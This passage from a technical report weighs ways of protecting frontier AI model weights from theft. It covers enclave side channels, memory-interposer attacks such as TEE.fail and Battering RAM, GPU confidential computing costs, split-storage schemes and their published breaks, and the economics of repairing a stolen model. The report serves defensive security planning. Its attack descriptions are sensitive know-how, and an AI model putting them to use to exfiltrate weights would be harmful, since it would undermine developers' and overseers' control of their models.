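The weakness was in the activation functions, the non-linear steps that follow the multiplications in each layer. Common versions of these functions run different code for different ranges of input. The operating system can't read the enclave's memory, but it can observe which areas the enclave uses, which reveals something about the numbers inside.

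The network was small, with 11 inputs. Spielman and colleagues recovered all the weights and biases of its first layer, and some from deeper layers under certain conditions. About 20 queries per weight gave an average error below 1 per cent. At that rate, a single layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs would take more than 300 million queries, so the experiment does not show that the attack is practical against a large language model.

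This still matters for split storage, because most schemes perform these same non-linear steps in the enclave. The remedy is to write the steps so that they use memory in the same way for every input, as developers of cryptographic software already do. Spielman and colleagues found that popular machine-learning libraries often lack this precaution.

Newer enclaves have similar leaks. AMD's *TDXRay* notice describes a research tool that lets the host computer trace the memory use of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. AMD considers such techniques already known and outside the scope of what its own SEV-SNP protects against, and advises developers to write code whose memory use does not reveal secrets.

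A flaw called Fabricked is more serious because it defeats a protection AMD did promise. According to Tom's Hardware, a cloud provider could use the motherboard's firmware (its built-in start-up software) to read protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. AMD's security model treats that firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should have prevented this.

### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

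In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server enclaves. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory and the rest of the computer. The table draws on the researchers' accounts, the manufacturers' notices and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

| Attack | Main institutions | Memory type | Access needed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4 | physical | up to $1,000 |
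| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | DDR4 | physical, with privileged control of the machine | under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR5 (newer) | physical, with control of the operating system | under $1,000 |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that earlier published estimates put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts.

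TEE.fail exploits the way servers encrypt their memory. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer who can't read the values can still see when one recurs. Earlier SGX processors for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that the weakness came with the change that raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The higher limit made room for whole models.

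The researchers used TEE.fail to extract the key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine. Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With that key, they could forge attestations for computers with no protection and present an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from another computer as their own. They did not use the attack to read a model's weights.

This is worse for a model's owner than a leak of individual numbers. An owner who sends secret weights to any machine that passes attestation would also send them to an impostor, whether they are the whole model or the small secret part of a split one.

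The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement treats such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* notice states the same about Battering RAM. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

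Owners can reduce the danger by accepting attestations only from specific processors they know are in a secure place. This is fairly easy for a company with its own data centres, but it doesn't stop someone who gets physical access to those processors. Researchers at KU Leuven mention maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes, and add that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

Physical attacks matter most to a company that ships its model to customers, because it can't put guards and locked doors around the hardware.

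### Enclaves that include the GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its H100 chips. The GPU and a protected virtual machine on the CPU set up shared encryption keys, and the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation before using the GPU. The weights then travel to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts them in a region of its memory that the host computer can't read. The GPU computes there at normal speed, so nobody has to divide the model.

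The protection depends on both the virtual machine and the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has the weights and control of the GPU, however secure the GPU is. A flaw in a CPU's attestation, such as the one behind TEE.fail, therefore undermines the GPU's attestation too.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* is an unusually detailed independent review of the H100's protection by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026). They found that the GPU's software encrypts most bulk data and commands but leaves some information about them exposed, such as the status of commands and signals that a task has finished. The time a transfer takes can also reveal its size. An attacker could use these leaks to infer what kind of work the GPU is doing and, in some cases, interfere with the order of operations.

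Gu and colleagues did not recover any weights. Their findings are still a reason for caution, because they couldn't inspect the closed software that handles most of a model's data and could only infer what NVIDIA had done there. They also tested only one GPU, because their system did not support several in confidential mode.

The H100 does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so GPUs that share a model have to communicate through the host. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a full rack of GPUs, but not to the network between racks.

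Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs also encrypt their own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, say the GPUs do, but Jain, Go and Mahajan say the GPUs only control access to it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights in GPU memory as encrypted, yet they attribute the performance overhead of encryption only to the connections between chips, which fits the second account better. The disagreement matters only if an attacker can target the chip package. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated attacks of that kind, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

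Other research in 2026 has found weaknesses in the memory of ordinary graphics cards. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that uses Rowhammer, in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours. GPUBreach gives the attacker control of the whole computer, even with a standard hardware safeguard switched on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two related attacks, one of which took over a computer with an RTX 3060 card. These results show that GPU memory is a less reliable security boundary than it once seemed, but they are not evidence that confidential mode fails.

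### What enclosing everything costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much enclaves slow down complete Llama 2 models. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested newer GPUs with larger models, including MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. Both teams used the same or equivalent hardware without the protection as their baseline.

| Protected hardware | Task | Slowdown |
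|---|---|---|
| One CPU with SGX | running Llama 2 7B | 5–6% |
| One CPU with TDX | running Llama 2 7B | 6–11% |
| Two CPUs with TDX | running Llama 2 | 12–24% |
| One H100 GPU | running Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Four B200 GPUs | running MiniMax-M2.7 | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200 GPUs | running MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% |
| Eight B200 GPUs | training models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 11–13% |

Including the GPU in the enclave removes most of the 50-fold slowdown that led early designers to split models. Chrapek and colleagues observe that the designers of earlier systems gave up some security by putting only parts of a model in an enclave, and justified this by the enclave's poor performance.

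How much confidential mode slows Blackwell GPUs depends heavily on the software and the workload. It hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it goes through an encrypted channel. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step of text generation, this made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, each step took 1.04 times as long.

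Communication between GPUs is harder to speed up, because they have to encrypt what they send each other. This slows the processing of the user's prompt most. With eight GPUs and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the slowdown was about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens, though single runs varied by about 2 percentage points. Poorly configured software ran 30 to 40 per cent slower.

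Asad and Grunseid have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, but their method is sound. They ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off, and they also published the unfavourable results. NVIDIA also reports overhead in the low single-digit percentages.

Their tests cover only one machine with eight GPUs. In confidential mode, a GPU cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so traffic between machines must take a slower route through the CPU. For H100 systems, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second on that route, compared with 40 without confidential computing. The slowdown for a model spread over many machines is therefore uncertain and could be much larger.

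Split storage no longer has a clear speed advantage. The ArrowCloak prototype spent most of its time moving data and removing the disguise, and any scheme that passes every layer's results between a GPU and a separate enclave is unlikely to match the speed of a GPU that keeps the whole calculation inside the protected area.

### The case for protecting all the weights

An owner who encloses the whole model no longer needs the first three premises, because an intruder on the ordinary part of the machine gets no usable weights. The owner still needs the fourth premise, but so does an owner who splits the model, because an attacker who breaks the enclave can combine the secret part with the exposed copy.

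For levels 4 and 5 of its security scale, which concern attackers backed by states, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, with these conditions:

- The enclave has protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the enclave and stays there.
- The enclave runs only code that experts have audited and signed, and that code uses the weights only for the AI workload.

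For level 5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights.

Current server processors do not by themselves meet the condition on physical attacks, as Intel's and AMD's replies to TEE.fail show. A company would have to make up for this by controlling who can reach the servers. That is a weaker guarantee than RAND had in mind if the attacker is a state that can recruit a technician.

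Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a system of this kind should work:

1. The owner encrypts the finished weights. Ordinary storage is then good enough for the encrypted file.
2. The enclave starts and sends an attestation to a key server, along with a newly made public key.
3. The key server checks that the attestation belongs to an approved program. It then encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
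4. The enclave decrypts the weights and begins to answer requests.

The design moves much of the risk from the weights to the key server and the enclave's program. If the key server belongs to a cloud provider, for example, an intruder with an administrator's account might change the server's rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. RAND's condition on keys implies a key server inside the enclave for levels 4 and 5, which is harder to build. For especially dangerous models, the white paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when the system needs to load the weights.

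The enclave's program can read every weight, so a bug in it could expose the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program small, using few outside components, and letting all parties inspect its source code. Its build process should give exactly the same result each time, so that others can confirm the running program matches the code they inspected. Owners should also withdraw old versions' access to keys, because an attacker could restart a version with a known flaw.

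Even a perfect system of this kind protects the weights only while it runs the model, not in backups or during training.

The white paper is a reference design and does not claim that Anthropic runs Claude this way. Jain, Go and Mahajan think most AI inference still runs without confidential computing. They blame a delay of about 10 to 20 per cent, which is well above the delays in the recent GPU measurements. If delay is the main obstacle, it should be shrinking, at least for models that fit on one machine.

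### What partial protection can still offer

The most practical reason to keep only part of a model in an enclave is that many AI accelerators can't run inside one. Chrapek and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, NVIDIA supported confidential computing on its H100 and B100 systems but not on older or less powerful GPUs such as the A100. A company with thousands of older chips might accept weaker protection until it replaces them. Many phones and other consumer devices also have no enclave that includes their AI accelerator.

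In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) propose splitting a language model on such devices between an SGX enclave and an unprotected GPU, according to how sensitive each operation is and how much computation it needs. The enclave holds the parts they consider easiest to exploit, including the LoRA additions from fine-tuning. Random masks hide the data sent to the GPU.

They tested a version of LLaMA-2 cut down to four layers:

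| Where the model ran | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| GPU only | 17.40 |
| SecureInfer | 8.44 |
| Enclave only | 1.81 |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times as fast as the enclave alone and about half as fast as the unprotected GPU. These timings may not come from a real enclave, because the test machine had a Core i9-14900KF, a recent desktop processor, and Intel has discontinued SGX on processors for personal computers. The paper is also inconsistent about which steps run in the enclave. Its abstract places the non-linear steps there and most matrix multiplications on the GPU, but its table of components shows nearly the reverse.

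SecureInfer's security test doesn't show whether someone could rebuild the model from the part on the GPU, which is the attack that defeated earlier schemes. Nayan and colleagues simulated a thief who only queries the model and trains an imitation on its answers, without using the exposed weights. With SecureInfer's defences, the imitation produced the same tokens as the original 56.4 per cent of the time. Those defences included random changes to the answers, so the figure doesn't isolate the protection that comes from splitting the model.

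A better argument for partial protection is that a small enclave is easier to check. A confidential virtual machine contains an operating system, drivers and a large AI framework, and a flaw in any of these could expose the whole model. The GPU adds its own closed software, and Gu and colleagues counted 1,588 types of command on one of the channels between CPU and GPU. An enclave that only removes masks and performs non-linear steps could have a few thousand lines of code, which experts could examine thoroughly.

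The benefit of a small enclave is limited, because small code can still leak. The network that Spielman and colleagues attacked was tiny, and the weakness was in a basic mathematical function. A small enclave also runs on the same processors as a large one, so it is just as vulnerable to TEE.fail. An owner who chooses a small enclave reduces the risk of a flaw in complex software but adds the risk that the weights left outside are enough to rebuild the model. So far, the evidence for the second risk is stronger.

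Partial protection could also serve as a second defense for a model that already runs in confidential mode. An intruder who broke the GPU's protection would find an incomplete or disguised copy and would still need the secret part. This helps only if the secret part is somewhere the same flaw doesn't reach, such as a separate machine with a different kind of processor. If both defenses depend on one Intel processor, breaking it defeats both. Keeping them apart would add delay at every protected layer of the model, and the extra security would depend on how hard the missing weights are to replace.

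CloakLM, which Jain, Go and Mahajan published in June 2026, is a software layer meant to complement confidential computing. It leaves all the weights in the GPU's memory but scatters them in random order and can rearrange them while the model runs. The model's own software keeps a map of their locations. Someone who captures the raw memory contents from outside gets the scattered weights without the map.

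The researchers tested CloakLM against two earlier attacks, on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In about eight hours, they reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a model from captured memory without CloakLM, but could not reassemble even 64 megabytes with it. CloakLM did not measurably change speed in normal use. It also fills the link between the CPU and the GPU with harmless traffic, which increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

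Both attacks rely on weights being laid out in memory in an orderly way, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts to the new layout. Jain, Go and Mahajan claim only to make theft more expensive. They also assume that the host computer's operating system and drivers are secure, because anyone who controls those can read the map. CloakLM may therefore help against someone who taps the hardware in a rented data centre, but not against an intruder who has taken over the inference server. Upload limits, which cap how much data can leave a company's servers, hinder that intruder because the weights are so large.

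## How frontier models differ from the models that were tested

Hardly any research on split storage concerns frontier models. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes the method as intended for devices that users control and for hardware without GPU enclaves. Zhou, Li and colleagues exclude GPUs with confidential computing from their study. The owner of a frontier model therefore has to judge which findings carry over. Some differences in the table favour the owner and others favour the thief.

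| | Most tested models | Frontier models | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | public | usually secret | mostly the owner |
| Result of private training | a small change to public weights | all the weights | the thief |
| Size | up to a few billion weights | a trillion or more | depends on the scheme |
| Location | a device in the thief's hands | guarded data centres | the owner |
| Likely thief | the device's owner | a state or rival company | the thief |
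| Complete copies | needed until release | in constant use | the thief |

### A base model that nobody else has

A frontier developer usually trains its own base model and keeps it secret, so attacks that compare the exposed weights with public ones may not apply. The table sorts the published attacks by their stated assumptions.

| Attack | Needs a public base model? | What else the attacker needs |
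|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attack by Zhang and colleagues | yes | the model's answers to a few hundred queries |
| ArrowMatch | yes | a little labelled data |
| Attack on ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* | yes, the exact one | only the disguised weights |
| Attack on the combined formula by Zhou, Li and colleagues | yes, the exact one | several disguised copies and a little labelled data |
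| Attack on reused noise by Saini and colleagues | no | access to the working enclave's masking step |
| Recovery of the output layer by Carlini and colleagues | no | detailed scores from the customer interface |
| Recovery of small networks from their answers | no | a very large number of queries |
| Repair by further training | no | text and computing power |
| TEE.fail and similar hardware attacks | no | physical access to the server |

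Four of the attacks need a public base model to work as published, and these four defeated the widest range of schemes. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, the attack failed almost completely when an independently trained model was used instead of the true base. A secret base model is therefore a real advantage for a frontier developer.

An owner can block some of the other attacks by never reusing noise and by withholding detailed scores from customers. Repair by further training is harder to prevent because it doesn't depend on a mistake in the scheme.

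The table lists only published attacks. Researchers assumed a public base model because companies often build phone models from one, so they had little reason to look for attacks that work without it. The attack by Saini and colleagues shows that a base model is not always necessary.

### Substitutes for the missing base model

In the 2024 benchmark, a public base model supplied rough replacements for the hidden weights. A thief who copied most of a frontier model would lack those replacements, but the copied weights would be fully trained. If they are a good enough starting point, the thief may not need a public base model.

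In the pruning studies, models with half their layers missing recovered with far less training than a new model needed, which suggests that the exposed weights could save an attacker a lot of training. This applies to schemes that leave most weights unchanged. If the owner has disguised every matrix, the exposed copy is a poor starting point until someone removes the disguise.

Developers often release several versions of a model, and two versions may come from the same base. A thief who obtained the complete weights of an older version could also use them in place of the public model used in the published attacks. RAND counted one definite and one arguable case by 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

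Some companies also release the weights of models related to their closed ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

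However, similar scores do not imply similar weights. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two separate Chinese companies, did about as well on the same test. The attacks that use a public base model need weights that match almost column by column, which is likely only if one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company's open and closed models are related in this way, but the company can. It should compare a secret model with every model it has published before relying on the secrecy of that model's base.

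### What the owner has to hide

When a bank fine-tunes a public model on its own records, it owns only the changes from fine-tuning, and TEESlice can keep all of those changes in an enclave.

All of a frontier model's weights come from private training. Its general ability to write, reason and program is spread over the whole network, and nobody has found a small group of weights that contains it. An owner who hides 1 per cent of the weights therefore exposes 99 per cent of what the training produced. The scheme can succeed only if the exposed knowledge is unusable without the hidden part, even after an attacker tries to repair the model. This is a much stronger claim than the one TEESlice relies on.

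SLIP is one of the few schemes that rely on this claim for complete language models. Refael and colleagues propose a measure of how well such a split works:

κ = (error of the complete model) / (error of the model a thief builds from the exposed part)

If the average error is 2.0 for the complete model and 2.5 for the thief's model, κ is 0.8. A value close to 1 means the exposed part has helped the thief build a model almost as good as the original. The owner wants κ to stay low for every efficient method the thief might use.

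The measure suits a model built for one task better than a model that performs thousands. It averages the error over a chosen set of tasks, but a thief may want only one ability, such as finding software flaws. A split could score well on average and still leave that ability easy to restore. Abilities fail at different rates. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B lost accuracy in mathematics well before it lost general knowledge. An owner would have to attempt repairs and then test each ability that matters, but a frontier model has far more abilities than anyone can test thoroughly.

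Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to choose which weights to hide. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, has 896 experts in each of 92 layers and selects 16 per layer for each token. If each expert consists of three matrices, as is usual, these experts hold about 97 per cent of the weights. Hiding a few of these experts would affect only the tokens that use them.

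The weights outside those experts are used for every token, so they seem like better ones to keep secret. They make up only 2 or 3 per cent of Kimi K3's weights but account for about half of the multiplications with weights, because the model uses so few of its experts at a time. An enclave that held all of these weights would need relatively little memory but a great deal of computing power.

### Fitting the secret into an enclave

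Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with one trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token. At two bytes per weight, the complete model takes up 2 terabytes.

A scheme that hides scattered weights, such as NNSplitter, must also store each weight's position. In a model with a trillion weights, an uncompressed position takes 5 bytes, more than the weight itself. Compression can reduce this, but not below the minimum in the last column.

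| Share kept secret | Number of weights | Size of the values | Minimum size of the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 20 million | 40 MB | 43 MB |
| 1% | 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 20% | 200 billion | 400 GB | 90 GB |

Schemes that hide whole layers or matrices avoid almost all of the cost of storing positions.

Saini and colleagues list typical enclave capacities of 16 to 64 megabytes for Arm's TrustZone and 128 megabytes for early versions of Intel's SGX. The values of 0.002 per cent of the weights would fit into a larger TrustZone enclave, but storing their positions as well would bring the total to at least 83 megabytes. That is too much for an ordinary TrustZone enclave, though special designs such as TZ-LLM can use far more memory. The other two secrets in the table need a server. Newer server enclaves have gigabytes of protected memory, and Intel's allow up to 1 terabyte,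 which is enough for even the largest secret. Memory is therefore a serious limit on phones, but it is no longer the main limit in data centres.

Computing with the secret weights is a bigger problem. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the enclave has to perform one multiplication per secret weight per token. Saini and colleagues' test program took more than 70 milliseconds for a matrix with about 59 million weights. At that rate, 20 million secret weights would take about 24 milliseconds per token, 10 billion would take 12 seconds and 200 billion would take four minutes.

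Their program used only one processor thread, and a well-optimised one would be many times faster. A mixture-of-experts model also needs less computation per token. If the owner spread the secret weights evenly through a model like Kimi K2, each token would use about 3 per cent of them, which would reduce the 12 seconds to about 0.4. Keeping 1 per cent of the weights in an enclave without a GPU would still be demanding.

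### Traffic for every token

The GPU and the enclave also have to exchange data, and the amount depends more on where the secret weights are than on how many there are. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and passes 7,168 numbers from one layer to the next. Suppose that every layer contains some secret weights and needs just one exchange with the enclave. At two bytes per number, the traffic for one token is

93 layers × 2 directions × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 2.7 megabytes.

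This figure is the same whether the owner hides 0.002 or 20 per cent of the weights. A server that generates 1,000 tokens per second for all its users would move 2.7 gigabytes per second. Masks like SLIP's, which use four-byte numbers, would double that. Most schemes also need several exchanges per layer, so they would move even more data.

Fast connections inside a server can carry this much data, but the delay from each exchange is harder to avoid. Each layer needs the result of the one before it, so the exchanges happen one after another. At 100 microseconds each, 93 exchanges would add about 9 milliseconds to every token. This would slow a model from 100 tokens per second for each user to about 52.

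The owner could reduce the delay by putting the secret in a few layers, but that may make the secret easier to replace. When NNSplitter confined all its changes to the first layer, fine-tuning repaired the damage.

One advantage of larger models is that exchanging data is a smaller part of the work, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the traffic but quadruples the multiplications. Based on the dimensions Saini and colleagues give for one matrix, the GPU performs about 3,200 multiplications for every number that enters or leaves the matrix in Llama-3-8B, and about 12,500 in Llama 3.1 405B.

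Mixture-of-experts models lose much of this advantage because their experts are small. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as Llama-3-8B, but based on its published dimensions, one of its expert matrices allows only about 1,700 multiplications per number, roughly half as many as the matrix in Llama-3-8B.

Secure masks also require more computation in larger models. Saini and colleagues estimate that an enclave computing fresh noise for the 405-billion-weight model would need almost 1 second per layer. They give a total of up to 32 seconds per token, apparently using the 32 layers of the smaller Llama. The larger model has 126 layers, so the total would be about two minutes per token. Precomputing the noise would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

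### A thief with a training budget

An intruder in a data centre has far less time than someone who owns the device. This helps the developer most against attacks that need a working enclave, such as the one on reused noise. It helps less once the thief has copied the exposed weights, because a state or rival company can then study them for months on its own computers.

Such a thief also has far more data than the studies assume. The studies usually limit the thief to 1 per cent of the training set, but even that would be a lot of data for a frontier model. Kimi Team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and 1 per cent of that is 155 billion, more than NVIDIA used to retrain Minitron with the complete model as a teacher. A rival AI company would not be bound by the limit anyway, since it has trillions of tokens of its own.

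A rival's engineers already know how to train large models and diagnose a damaged one. RAND points out that a model's architecture is much easier to steal than its weights because an engineer can remember it, and that the weights themselves may reveal it. The owner of a frontier model should therefore assume that the thief understands both the model's design and the protection scheme, and rely only on the secret inside the enclave.

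RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen frontier model would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. With split storage, a thief would also have to pay to repair the model. That added cost may deter a small criminal group, but it is a weaker deterrent to an organisation that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

### When a damaged frontier model is worth repairing

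A wealthy thief still has to consider whether the repaired model would be better than one anyone can download, which depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general gap at about four months.

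The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which particularly worries governments. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months in tests during 2025. For finding and fixing software flaws, *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) cites benchmarks that show a gap of about eight months and other evaluators who consider it shorter.

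These figures set a limit on how much damage a thief can tolerate. A repaired copy of Claude Fable 5.2 that had lost more than 31 points on Raschka's index would be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs no repair. Time matters as well. If open-weight models keep advancing at the same pace as closed ones, the thief's remaining lead is roughly

lead when repaired = gap at the time of theft − time spent on repair − ability still missing,

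with each term in months of progress. Suppose that the gap is three months, the repair takes one month and the repaired model is still one month of progress below the original. The thief then has a one-month lead over people who simply waited. With a gap of six and a half months, as in cybersecurity, the lead would be four and a half months.

A scheme that delays a thief by half a year could therefore remove most of the benefit of stealing a released model, even if somebody later breaks it. This is the strongest argument for using an imperfect scheme on a frontier model. Nobody publicly broke ArrowCloak for about a year, longer than any of these gaps. However, its owner could not have known in advance that it would last, and a state that found an attack would have no reason to publish it.

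The argument is weaker for models that a company has not released. Raschka compares only publicly available closed models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief who stole an unreleased model could gain a longer lead, and so could spend longer repairing it and still benefit. The open-weight gap is also an average over many tasks, so a stolen model might keep a large advantage in one of them for much longer.

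*Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that a gap between release dates differs from the time a particular group needs to adopt another model. A company that has built its products around one model may need months to switch, while a state looking for software flaws could try a new model the same day. The gap is best read as a rough guide to the value of a theft, and an owner should measure it separately for the abilities that matter most.

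### Complete copies during training and updates

A company that ships a finished model to phones can split the model once and then put the complete version in secure storage. A frontier developer keeps using complete versions for training, research and updates, and splitting the model for inference does not protect those versions.

The same schemes would be difficult to apply to training. The enclave calculates rW, the effect of noise r on the weights W, and can use the result only while W stays the same. After a training step changes the weights by ΔW, the correct value is r(W + ΔW), so the enclave has to update its stored results. Training also sends error signals backwards through the network to determine how each weight should change. These signals depend on the secret weights, so a scheme would have to protect the signals as well as the data that pass forwards.

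Modern training combines updating the weights with running the model. In the reinforcement-learning stage that Kimi Team describes, the model improves by interacting with real and simulated environments. It runs much as it does for customers, but its weights keep changing. An owner could split the model during this stage, but would have to split it again after each update, and the training system would still hold the complete weights.

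Evaluation is easier to protect because testers who only need the model's answers can use a split version. But tests that change the model require either the complete weights or a controlled system that holds them. For example, a team that wants to know whether further training could remove the model's refusals needs to train it.

Each update to a model creates more copies of its weights. The new version starts as a complete model, moves from training to storage and then to the servers that run it, and may leave backups at every stage. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends protecting the files throughout this process. Its measures include strong authentication and temporary access rights for people who work on the computing clusters, authenticated encryption whenever a model moves between systems, and a block on copying weights to personal storage.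 Developers should also change the encryption keys when a model passes from training to serving, and servers should check the model's digital signature before loading it.

These controls are necessary with or without split storage, and they protect the model during the months before release, when its lead over open-weight models is greatest.
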